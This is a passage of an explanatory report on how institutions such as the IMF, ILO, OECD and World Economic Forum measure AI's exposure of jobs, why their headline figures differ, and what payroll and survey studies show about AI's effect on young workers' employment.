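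Neither news story gives a source for the 23 percent. New employment data or a revised list of countries could easily produce it. The exposed share ranges from about 4 to 46 percent across the low-income countries in the 2024 note. If a country with a tenth of the group's working-age people and an exposure of 46 percent left the list, the average would fall from 26 to just under 24. The 2024 list includes Nigeria and Bangladesh, both populous enough to shift the average. Georgieva may also have been quoting a newer index, or she may have misspoken. The 26 percent figure is the safest to compare with the 40 and 60 percent, because all three come from the same calculation.

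The assumption that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere matters more than a few percentage points either way. O*NET describes American jobs. Hurulle and Ekanayake (2026), in *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates*, a policy note from the Asian think tank LIRNEasia, ask whether a paediatrician in the United States does the same tasks as one in a developing country with more patients and less equipment. They think the assumption is more likely to hold for software engineers than for farmers.

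*Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), which measures tasks country by country, puts the AI exposure of workers in low-income countries about 0.8 US standard deviations below that of workers in high-income countries. If US scores followed a bell curve, that would be the distance between the middle worker and someone more exposed than 79 percent of workers. Most of the gap comes from differences in what people do within the same occupation, which the IMF's method cannot detect. The IMF's figure of 26 percent for low-income countries may therefore be too high, whichever year's employment data it is based on.

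### What the median decides

An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median, so about half of occupations qualify however capable AI is. If every occupation employed the same number of people, about 50 percent of workers would be highly exposed. The 60 percent figure for advanced economies is higher because their workers are somewhat concentrated in the more exposed half of occupations, while workers in low-income countries are heavily concentrated in the less exposed half.

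Pizzinelli and colleagues also report how many people work in occupations above other points in the ranking, so readers can see the effect of a different cut-off.

| Occupations counted as highly exposed | UK workers | Brazilian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 percent | about 75% | 50% |
| Top half (the IMF's choice) | almost 70% | 41% |
| Top 20 percent | 40% | under 15% |

With the same scores, moving the cut-off from the top half to the top fifth would reduce the figure for the United States from 60 percent to almost 30. The median is a common and convenient cut-off, but nothing in the data makes it the right one. Britain is more exposed than Brazil at every cut-off in the table, so the comparison between them is much more reliable than either country's percentage.

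Because the cutoff is the median, the figure can also stay the same as AI improves. Suppose AI becomes twice as good at everything the index covers, and the ratings double. The office job's score rises from 5.5 to 11 and the warehouse job's from 2.4 to 4.7, but the median doubles too, so the same occupations stay above it and the exposed share doesn't change. Georgieva could still cite 40 percent in October 2026, after almost three years of rapid improvement in AI, but that isn't evidence that the risk has stayed the same.

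Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that the exposure index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the total number of exposed workers and that attempting one would not be prudent. All five were among the eight people who wrote the note that, three months later, put 40 percent in its summary. The note repeats that the measures are relative, but a percentage of jobs looks like an absolute quantity, and few readers of a news story will learn that it depends on a ranking.

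### Ratings from before ChatGPT

Felten and colleagues published their index in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The index covers generative AI, since its ten applications include language modelling and image generation. But each application counts equally, so playing video games in real time affects the scores as much as language modelling, which has since become far more important for office work.

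The index also covers only "narrow" AI, software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions, and excludes systems that can think and act autonomously. AI agents, which carry out a long series of steps with little supervision, are much closer to the excluded systems. Because the index uses a list of separate abilities, an insurer can't tell from it whether an agent could settle a claim from start to finish.

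Some measures estimate the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, without ranking the job against others. These estimates can go out of date quickly. Hurulle and Ekanayake cite a study by Dominski and Lee in which the share for a customer service representative rose from about 50 percent with the language models of late 2022 to about 80 percent two years later.

The ranking of occupations may be less outdated than the ratings behind it. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that the original scores correlate positively with scores Felten's team produced in 2023 for language models alone. If AI improves most at the kinds of work where it was already strongest, the same occupations stay at the top. Agents and robots could still change the order, for instance by bringing AI into work that depends on using machinery.

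### How long will a judge be protected?

The split between 27 and 33 percent in advanced economies depends on θ, and therefore on which job features a few economists thought would keep people in charge. Pizzinelli and colleagues say they chose the eleven features using their own judgement. When they left out one component at a time, no single component dominated the result. That is reassuring about the calculation, but it can't show whether the features protect jobs in practice.

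The skills component is based on the reasoning that occupations with long training have more room to teach people to work with AI. Long training also tends to make workers expensive, which gives employers a stronger reason to replace them, but the score does not count this effect.

Jobs can also lose their protection from AI. A judge is protected largely because people will not accept a ruling from unsupervised AI, and Pizzinelli and colleagues expect this reluctance to weaken if AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. They tested this by varying the weight given to complementarity. In the example above, halving the adjustment raises the judge's exposure from 0.55 to 0.72 and the clerk's from 0.77 to 0.84. With no adjustment, both return to 0.9. The 60 percent figure would stay the same, but the 27 percent of workers who looked likely to benefit would lose the protection that separated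 them from the other 33 percent.

Countries could reach that point at different times. Melina and colleagues suggest that people may welcome medical consultations with AI where trained doctors are scarce, even if patients elsewhere would refuse them.

Even while the protection lasts, it applies to the occupation rather than to each worker in it. The note warns that workers in highly complementary jobs can still be displaced if they lack the skills to use AI or if their employer doesn't invest in it. It also mentions that higher productivity could reduce demand for some of these jobs, as happened in the clerks' office, where customers bought only slightly more when the price fell.

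### "60 percent of global jobs"

The Daily Trust story from Bangkok ran on allAfrica under the headline "Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs". Its first sentence gives the correct figure of about 40 percent, and 60 percent appears further down as the figure for advanced economies. The headline therefore overstates the global share by about 20 percentage points. The world average cannot be as high as 60 percent when the figure is 40 percent for emerging markets and lower still for low-income countries. Other outlets reported the same talk correctly, including Geo News in *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026).

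Mistaking exposure for job loss is a worse error than mixing up the global figure and the figure for advanced economies. The Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline published an article on the 2024 note under a web address about AI cutting 40 percent of jobs globally, even though the article explains that roughly half the exposed jobs in advanced economies may benefit from AI. A third of jobs in advanced economies have high exposure and low complementarity, which means that AI is relatively likely to take over important tasks in them, not that the jobs will disappear.

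The figure also isn't tied to a date. Melina and colleagues held the size of each industry and the tasks in each job fixed, and left out how fast firms adopt AI. They thought the results were most relevant to the short and medium term, because jobs change and people move over longer periods.

The argument for the index is that it ranks occupations and was never meant to forecast job losses. Nobody in 2023 could say with confidence how many jobs AI would be able to do, but it was reasonable to think it would affect clerks before farm workers. A government with a limited retraining budget needs to know which workers are likely to be affected first. The groups are still in use. In a January 2026 note, Jaumotte and colleagues link the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity.

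This is a better defense of the index than of how the IMF's own managing director has used it. She presented its ranking as a prediction before any headline did, telling AFP when the 2024 note came out that advanced economies and some emerging markets "are going to see 60 percent of their jobs impacted", as Daily Guardian's *AI to impact 60 pct of advanced economy jobs* reported. The note said that jobs were exposed and called the consequences hard to foresee.

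## What do other institutions say, and why do their numbers differ?

The IMF's 40 percent is one of several well-known figures for AI and jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates that about a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations exposed to AI. The World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, expects a net gain of 78 million jobs by 2030. The head of the AI company Anthropic has warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear. Much of the spread arises because the IMF and ILO figures measure exposure to AI, while the other two measure net job growth and potential job losses.

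### The headline figures

The ILO's estimate covers generative AI, which produces text, images and code. News stories publicized the estimate, including UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), whose full headline adds that the real risk is transformation, not replacement. Gilbert Houngbo, the ILO's director-general, made the same case in *A moment of choice* (2026), his report to the organization's annual conference.

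The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, puts the share of employment in occupations at the highest risk of automation at 27 percent across OECD countries. PACE (2026), the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, cites this figure in a draft resolution. The OECD also reports that in ten member countries, a third of job vacancies in 2021 and 2022 were in occupations highly exposed to AI.

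The OECD's newest index, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, ranks occupations by the gap between what the work requires and what AI can do in nine areas, including language, problem-solving and vision. A smaller gap means higher exposure. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports gaps of 0.8 for office and administrative work and 5.8 for legal work.

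According to the World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025), AI could help people do their work in about 10 percent of jobs in East Asia and the Pacific and 30 percent in advanced economies.

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecasts 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030. It draws on a survey of more than 1,000 companies that together employ over 14 million workers, so the typical respondent is a large employer.

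| Institution | Headline number | What it counts | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | 40% worldwide, 60% in advanced economies | workers in the more exposed half of occupations | no date | measure |
| ILO | about 25% worldwide | workers in occupations where generative AI could do some or most tasks | AI as of early 2025 | measure |
| OECD, cited by PACE | 27% in OECD countries | workers in occupations at highest risk of automation | no date | measure |
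| *The OECD AI exposure measure* | gaps, with no share of jobs | distance between AI's abilities and an occupation's demands | current AI, to inform the next 5 to 10 years | measure |
| World Bank | 10% in East Asia and the Pacific, 30% in advanced economies | jobs with tasks that AI complements | no date | measure |
| World Economic Forum | 170 million created, 92 million displaced | jobs, from all causes | to 2030 | forecast from a survey |

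Kowatek's *AI could create 78 million more jobs than it eliminates by 2030* quotes the Forum's finding that 40 percent of employers expect to reduce their workforce where AI can automate tasks. This figure is unrelated to the IMF's 40 percent. It is a share of employers, so a company that plans to cut ten of its 50,000 posts counts toward it.

### A judge and an insurance clerk

The IMF scores abilities, which makes judges highly exposed, and accounts for their protection in a separate complementarity score.

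The ILO scores tasks by how far generative AI could automate them. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) describes the index, which draws on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. In a survey, 1,640 workers rated a sample of tasks, experts revised some of the ratings, and language models extended the results to other tasks. A score of 0 means that AI cannot automate the task, and 1 means that AI could do it with no person involved.

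Each occupation then has an average score, $\mu$, and a standard deviation, $\sigma$, which shows how much its tasks differ from one another. The ILO sorts exposed occupations into four levels, but its rules for whether an occupation counts as exposed at all amount to one test:

$$\mu + \sigma \geq 0.5$$

| Occupation | IMF | ILO average and spread | ILO result | OECD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | high exposure, high complementarity | 0.31 and 0.08, total 0.39 | not exposed | among the largest |
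| Insurance clerk | high exposure, low complementarity | 0.64 and 0.02, total 0.66 | exposed, highest level | office work has the smallest |

Judges are among the 60 percent of workers in advanced economies whom the IMF considers exposed to AI, but not among the ILO's 34 percent for high-income countries. The two institutions still mostly agree about judges' prospects. The ILO's raters considered whether AI could do a task alone, so their scores already partly account for the need for human involvement, which the IMF measures separately. The IMF's group with high exposure and low complementarity, 33 percent of workers in advanced economies, is almost the same size as the ILO's exposed group, though the two groups include some different occupations.

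The scoring method can also change whether AI appears to threaten well-paid or badly paid work. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) correlates several exposure indices with wages, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation is 0.54 for the scores by Felten and colleagues, whose method the IMF uses, and 0.28 for the ILO's own 2023 index, so better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed on both. It is −0.56 for an older index by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who had experts judge whole occupations before generative AI existed, so on that index worse-paid occupations tend to be more exposed.

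### Where the line falls

Taxi and van drivers have an average score of 0.28 in the ILO's index, lower than judges, but they count as exposed because the scores for their tasks vary widely. Adding the standard deviation of 0.23 to the average gives 0.51, which just passes the test for exposure. Drivers are in the lowest of the four exposure levels, where AI could take over a few tasks but not most of the job.

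The "one in four" headline includes those drivers. Only 3.3 percent of the world's workers are in the highest level, with the insurance clerks, so the same index could equally support a headline of "one in thirty". In high-income countries, counting only the top two levels lowers the share from 34 to about 17 percent.

An older OECD study is even more sensitive to the cut-off. The Center for Jobs summarises it alongside Frey and Osborne's estimate that machines could do 47 percent of American jobs. The OECD researchers assessed the tasks within each job and found that 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries had at least a 70 percent chance of automation, and a further 32 percent had a chance between 50 and 70 percent. With a 50 percent cut-off, the OECD's figure would have been 46 percent, close to Frey and Osborne's.

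### Which AI?

The ILO's researchers scored tasks using language models available at the end of 2024, and half of the Polish workers they surveyed had never used generative AI. AI can now complete much longer tasks with little supervision, so the ILO's index probably understates exposure in occupations such as programming.

More capable AI doesn't always raise the scores. Between the ILO's 2023 and 2025 indices, the average occupation's score fell from 0.30 to 0.29. The researchers had scored some clerical tasks, such as taking meeting notes, as high as 0.9. They lowered those scores after two years of practical use showed how much human effort the tasks still needed. Over the same period, they raised the scores for web developers and several financial occupations.

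The OECD rates AI's abilities on five-level scales, and in 2025 it put current systems between levels 2 and 3. According to Wealth Professional, one more level of cognitive ability would extend high exposure beyond clerical work to computing, business and finance, and parts of management. Unlike the IMF's share of exposed jobs, the OECD's gaps between AI's abilities and those that jobs require shrink as AI improves.

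The numbers even depend on which AI model does the scoring. Hurulle and Ekanayake describe a study that gave identical instructions to ChatGPT and Claude and ranked occupations by how much their exposure had risen. Interior designers were among the top 40 in Claude's results but not in ChatGPT's.

### Jobs created and jobs lost

The World Economic Forum's report also gives a figure for "disruption", 22 percent of jobs by 2030, which is easy to mistake for losses. It is the sum of jobs created and jobs displaced. The World Economic Forum puts the 170 million new jobs at 14 percent of today's employment, which implies a base of about 1.2 billion jobs. The 92 million displaced jobs are then about 8 percent, and the net gain of 78 million is between 6 and 7 percent. Headlines can therefore report the same forecast as 22 percent disruption, 8 percent displacement or a net gain of more than 6 percent.

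The World Bank studied robots in five Southeast Asian countries and found that the people who lose jobs can be very different from those who get the new ones. Between 2018 and 2022, robots helped create jobs for about 2 million skilled formal workers and displaced about 1.4 million low-skilled ones. Total formal employment rose by around 600,000, but a displaced assembly worker could rarely take an engineer's job.

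The World Economic Forum's (2025) forecast of a net gain in jobs includes the effects of the green transition, population change, economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension, although Kowatek's headline suggests that it is about AI alone. Executives were gloomier when the Forum asked them about AI specifically. UK Malayalee's *Global economy faces uncertainty in 2026 as AI reshapes jobs worldwide* (2026) reports that 54 percent expected AI to eliminate existing jobs and 24 percent expected it to create new ones. These are shares of executives, so they don't show how many jobs either group had in mind. Surveys of existing companies also miss jobs at firms that don't exist yet, and new firms supplied all of the net US job growth when computers spread through offices.

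### How much do poor countries count?

The IMF's 60 percent figure covers advanced economies, while the ILO's 25 percent covers the whole world, though people often compare the two. The ILO's figure for rich countries is 34 percent. So about 26 points of the difference come from the method (and slightly different country groups), and about nine from including poorer countries.

In the ILO's global model, exposure is 25 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 20 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 11 percent in low-income countries. Gmyrek and colleagues applied the same index to detailed surveys from 50 countries and got 32 percent for high-income and 15 percent for low-income economies. They think even the lower figures are too high for poor countries, where the same job title involves fewer analytical tasks.

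The Forum's percentages are based on 1.2 billion jobs, only about a third of world employment. Most of the workers left out are in poorer countries, and many of them do informal work.

### Company leaders and a central banker

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. This was his own judgement, not based on an index or survey. Anthropic sells AI to businesses, so predicting that AI can replace junior staff advertises its product, though it also invites regulation.

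Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly disagreed with Amodei the following month. He expected AI to change everyone's job, and to create some jobs while destroying others. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so it benefits if governments and the public stay relaxed about AI. Both men's commercial interests are a good reason to prefer forecasts whose workings other people can check, though they don't make either man wrong.

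Central banks don't sell AI, but they need to know why people are out of work, because lower interest rates can revive weak spending but can't retrain workers. Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada warned in Bangkok that AI might automate the new jobs it creates. That is a reason to doubt that AI will add jobs overall, but he gave no estimate.

### Forecasts old enough to check

Unemployment across OECD countries was 4.9 percent in May 2026, a year after Amodei's interview, according to the OECD (2026). That was the early end of his range, so the fastest version of his forecast was wrong, but the range runs until 2030.

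Frey and Osborne first published their 47 percent estimate in 2013, with a horizon of "the next decade or two". They estimated what machines could do, not how many people employers would dismiss. Many people read the figure as a forecast of job losses, and as a forecast it looks badly wrong so far: the OECD's employment rate was at a historic high of 72.1 percent in early 2026. The second decade, however, runs until 2033. Frey and Osborne were right to rank office support near the top, but their ranking has already aged badly in one respect. The experts they consulted assumed that most creative and non-routine intellectual work would stay out of AI's reach, whereas newer indices rate writing and analysis as highly exposed.

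The World Economic Forum predicted in 2020 that 85 million jobs would disappear and 97 million would emerge by 2025. Nobody can properly check that forecast, or the one for 2030, because national statistics record how many people have jobs but seldom why a particular job began or ended.

### Agreement on clerks, disagreement on rules

The IMF, the ILO and the OECD all put clerical work at or near the top of their lists of jobs most exposed to AI. The ILO's Houngbo argues that AI will transform occupations more often than it eliminates them, because most include tasks that still need people. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD doesn't intend its index as a prediction of job loss.

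People can still lose their jobs when work is transformed, as in the clerks' office that lost eleven posts. A job can also disappear without any exposure. The ILO's brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work because offices stopped using typewriters, not because anyone invented a machine to repair them.

The Forum forecasts the net change in jobs worldwide, while the exposure indices give no such forecast. Electron Libre's *According to the OECD, AI does not destroy jobs* reports the OECD's finding that total employment grew in the regions most exposed to digital technologies. This is encouraging, but it covers digital technology in general, so it is weak evidence about AI that can do analytical work. The institutions are also more cautious than Amodei about how quickly AI will affect jobs. Houngbo predicts that most jobs will survive "at least in the short term",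 and the OECD saw only a limited role for language models in young people's difficulties by mid-2026.

The sharpest policy disagreement is over labour-market rules. The World Bank lists "rigid labour market institutions" among the obstacles that keep workers from moving to new jobs, and Georgieva also wants flexible labour markets. Houngbo, whose organisation brings together governments, employers and unions, argues that existing standards, including those on dismissal, remain highly relevant. The OECD wants rules that balance workers' security against firms' need to adapt, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD Employment Outlook 2026*.

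Rules that slow dismissals affect the two offices differently, which partly explains the dispute. They give the shrinking office time to lose its eleven posts through retirement, but they can also make the growing office hesitate to hire twelve people it might later have to keep. The World Bank places some blame on workers' protections, but it also warns that taxes favouring capital over labour can lead firms to automate too much. Governments could therefore protect jobs by changing those taxes, without making dismissal harder.

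## Has AI already reduced employment?

Researchers have not found a fall in total employment that they can attribute to AI. They have found that employers, at least in the United States, are hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI, but disagree about how much of this is due to AI. US payroll records show a wide gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations, while a large national survey shows a much narrower one.

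National job totals can't show whether AI has reduced employment. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when they were expected to add 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Many things could cause one weak month, so researchers compare groups of workers. If employment falls among claims clerks and grows among dishwashers, a general slump can't be the whole explanation. The comparison assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

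### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

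Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, 100 young workers would have become 110, but there were only 89:

$$1 - \frac{89}{110} \approx 0.19$$

Almost half of the 19 percent gap in the headlines comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of young people in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Among older workers, aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent.

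The gap barely shows in the totals. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Even among 22- to 25-year-olds, total employment fell by 1.9 percent. The two most exposed groups of occupations started with 57 percent of this age group's jobs, so their decline lowered its total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those points.

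Employers produced the gap by hiring less. After 2022 young people left their jobs less often, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. If firms were dismissing young staff because of AI, departures from exposed jobs should have risen. Base pay hardly changed with exposure, although the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

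Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to compare occupations where people hand tasks over to AI (automated use) with those where they work on tasks with its help. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. The association weakened steadily with age. Using AI for help with tasks was not associated with job losses, and among workers in their forties it was associated with slightly faster growth. The decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways.

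The gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. News stories about earlier versions of the study gave 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Comparing the old 13 percent with the new 19 percent would therefore overstate how fast the gap has grown.

### Do other American data agree?

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and workers in occupations exposed to AI relative to the US economy, so the result needs to be checked against other data.

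*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, uses government records that link workers to their employers to compare industries within each state, ranked by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by about 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Again the main cause was a drop in hiring, which appeared in most sectors. The records identify a worker's industry rather than occupation, so a young programmer and a young receptionist at the same bank count as equally exposed.

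In Tucker's data, the hiring rate for young workers was almost back to normal by early 2025, but only because the number of young workers it is divided by had fallen. An industry that employs 100 young workers and hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40 percent. If it then employs only 88 and hires 35, the rate is still about 40 percent, although it hires five fewer a year.

The American Community Survey, a large household survey, gives a much weaker result. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew by about 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and the margin of error includes zero. The ADP gap over a comparable period was 13 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources and found similar gaps, of 21 and 23 points, in professional, information and financial services. The sources differ mainly in education,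 health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. Without the weights, the survey's gap is nearly 5 points, still far below ADP's. The 19 percent figure may therefore be about right for banks and software firms but too high for the country as a whole.

Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, used another household survey, the monthly Current Population Survey, to count young people who start new jobs. About 2 percent of those aged 22 to 25 start a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that share has been stable. The share starting in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a drop that is barely statistically significant.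 They found no such drop for people over 25.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used résumés and job postings to study employment within firms. They found slower hiring of junior workers, according to *How Much Labour Displacement*, Meng and Chen's (2026) review of what the employment studies can and cannot rule out. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites their results on junior employment as similar to the payroll findings. Data from within firms are useful because Tucker's comparison of industries could reflect young people moving between firms.

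Some of the adjustment happens without any change in the number of jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed a sample of 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and estimated how many of the tasks in each posting AI could do or speed up. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, about 52 percent of the decline came from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs and 39 percent from employers rewriting the tasks in jobs they still advertised (the rest came from both together). Postings for senior jobs changed first, which is some evidence against the idea that AI affects junior workers first.

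### Studies that find little or no effect

Most of the evidence above compares occupations or industries, but Denmark has data on which people and workplaces use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in eleven highly exposed occupations, including office clerks, accountants, software developers and journalists. Their late-2024 survey has answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after chatbots arrived.

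They found no difference in users' average earnings or hours by December 2024, and any effect of chatbots was no larger than 2 percent in either direction. Results were similar for daily users. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer people or dismiss more, including young workers. Strict employment law is unlikely to be the reason, because Danish firms can hire and fire almost as easily as American ones. A better explanation is that most users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, as 85 percent said they did.

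Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But when Humlum and Vestergaard compared employers that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, the adopters did not account for the decline. If firms were replacing junior workers with AI, the decline should have been steepest at the firms that used it.

AI could still be the cause in other ways. A firm that uses AI may win customers from one that doesn't, causing the second firm to stop hiring. Some firms may hold back on hiring because they expect AI to improve. The groups being compared also overlapped, since about 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to support chatbot use had still used chatbots at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise most of these problems as general weaknesses of studies that compare adopters with non-adopters. The Danish results are good evidence that chatbots had not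 directly replaced many workers by the end of 2024, but they don't cover the period after that, when AI agents could take on much longer tasks.

In the United States, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 percent who have no measured exposure. The two rates have moved together since late 2022. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. If unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3 to 6 percent, as in a severe recession, the change would be obvious. But if a quarter of the country's 160 million workers are in the exposed group, nearly 400,000 extra unemployed people could go unnoticed.

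Unemployment figures are also poor at detecting missing first jobs. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so graduates who have never worked aren't counted under any occupation. Someone who stops looking for work and returns to university isn't counted as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that fewer young people are starting exposed jobs is therefore consistent with their finding no rise in young people's unemployment in those occupations.

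The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compares employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Meng and Chen list its May 2026 report, by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn, among several that found no clear relative decline in the more exposed occupations. They also cite a study by Baird and colleagues, which found that firms' adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was positively associated with entry-level hiring. Growing firms may be more likely to buy such tools, which could explain the association. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI always reduces entry-level hiring, even in programming.

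| Study | Data | Comparison | Data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls (ADP) | ages 22–25, more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% gap |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | US employer records | ages 22–24, more and less exposed industries | mid-2025 | 12% fall |
| Anthropic | US household survey | most exposed workers and unexposed workers | published March 2026 | no clear rise in unemployment; 14% drop in young people starting exposed jobs |
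| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and official records | chatbot users and non-users | December 2024 | no average effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Budget Lab comparison, recalculated by Meng and Chen | US household survey | all ages, more and less exposed occupations | early 2026 | about 1% faster growth in exposed occupations, with a wide margin of error |

The American results conflict less than they seem. People aged 22 to 25 hold under a tenth of the jobs in the ADP sample, and little more than half of those jobs were in the exposed groups. The whole shortfall is about 1 percent of the sample's employment, which a comparison covering all ages could easily miss. The Danish finding is harder to reconcile with the payroll data because it concerns why employment fell among young workers, not only how much it fell.

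### Interest rates, slow hiring and older trends

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that this rise, the sharpest in four decades, is the most plausible explanation for the decline among young workers. When borrowing is expensive, firms tend to expand less and so need fewer recruits. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) adds that the job market for young workers began to worsen before many people could use ChatGPT.

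Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI-exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction work, for example, is very sensitive to them and barely exposed to AI. In their regressions, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and by 17.8 points after they adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity may miss the effect on office work, because it is based on the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Tucker used a different method and concluded that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, but not for the rapid drop in hiring. Interest rates were probably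 a contributing cause but not the main one.

A general hiring slowdown is a stronger rival explanation. When firms freeze hiring, older workers usually keep their jobs, while young people still have to find their first. US firms have recently been hiring and dismissing unusually few people. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* names the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, which was 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR.

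The slowdown could also produce a gap between more and less exposed occupations. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze shrinks that age group more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation and found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. But in a companion paper, Meng and Chen found similar relative declines for young workers in today's exposed jobs during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. These jobs can therefore lose young workers quickly without AI, although the United States has had no comparable recession since 2022, so a decline of this size is hard to explain by the business cycle alone.

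In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, Rodgers and Kassens jointly tested several explanations for the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds, including weaker demand for labour, job losses in manufacturing and rising demand for AI jobs. About a third of the rise was associated with growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. This sizeable share relates to employers' demand for people with AI skills and doesn't measure how much work AI has taken over.

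Another objection, made by Harvard economist David Deming in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), is that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, so the cause must be something else. The payroll records do show changes before the release. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. By mid-2020 it was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level, relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points.

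Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide that fall in two. The first 13 points undid the pandemic boom, and by November 2022 the exposed occupations were back where they had started. The decline then continued for more than three years, taking them another 17 points lower. A return to normal should have stopped in late 2022, so the further decline is good evidence that something else happened too, but it doesn't show what caused it.

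Remote work is one possible explanation. Inexperienced people learn less when their colleagues are at home, which may make firms less willing to hire them, and many jobs exposed to AI are easy to do remotely. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment to the payroll data, the relative decline only shrank from 18 points to 15. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used job postings and online professional profiles instead.

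Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, halving the relative decline from 18 points to 9 once the share of graduates in each occupation is taken into account. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. One reading is that something other than AI, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, hurt graduates' job prospects. The other is that AI is best at the kind of written, teachable knowledge that degrees provide, so adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as the ends of a range. They found a clear gap among occupations with few graduates, which a problem specific to university education would not easily explain.

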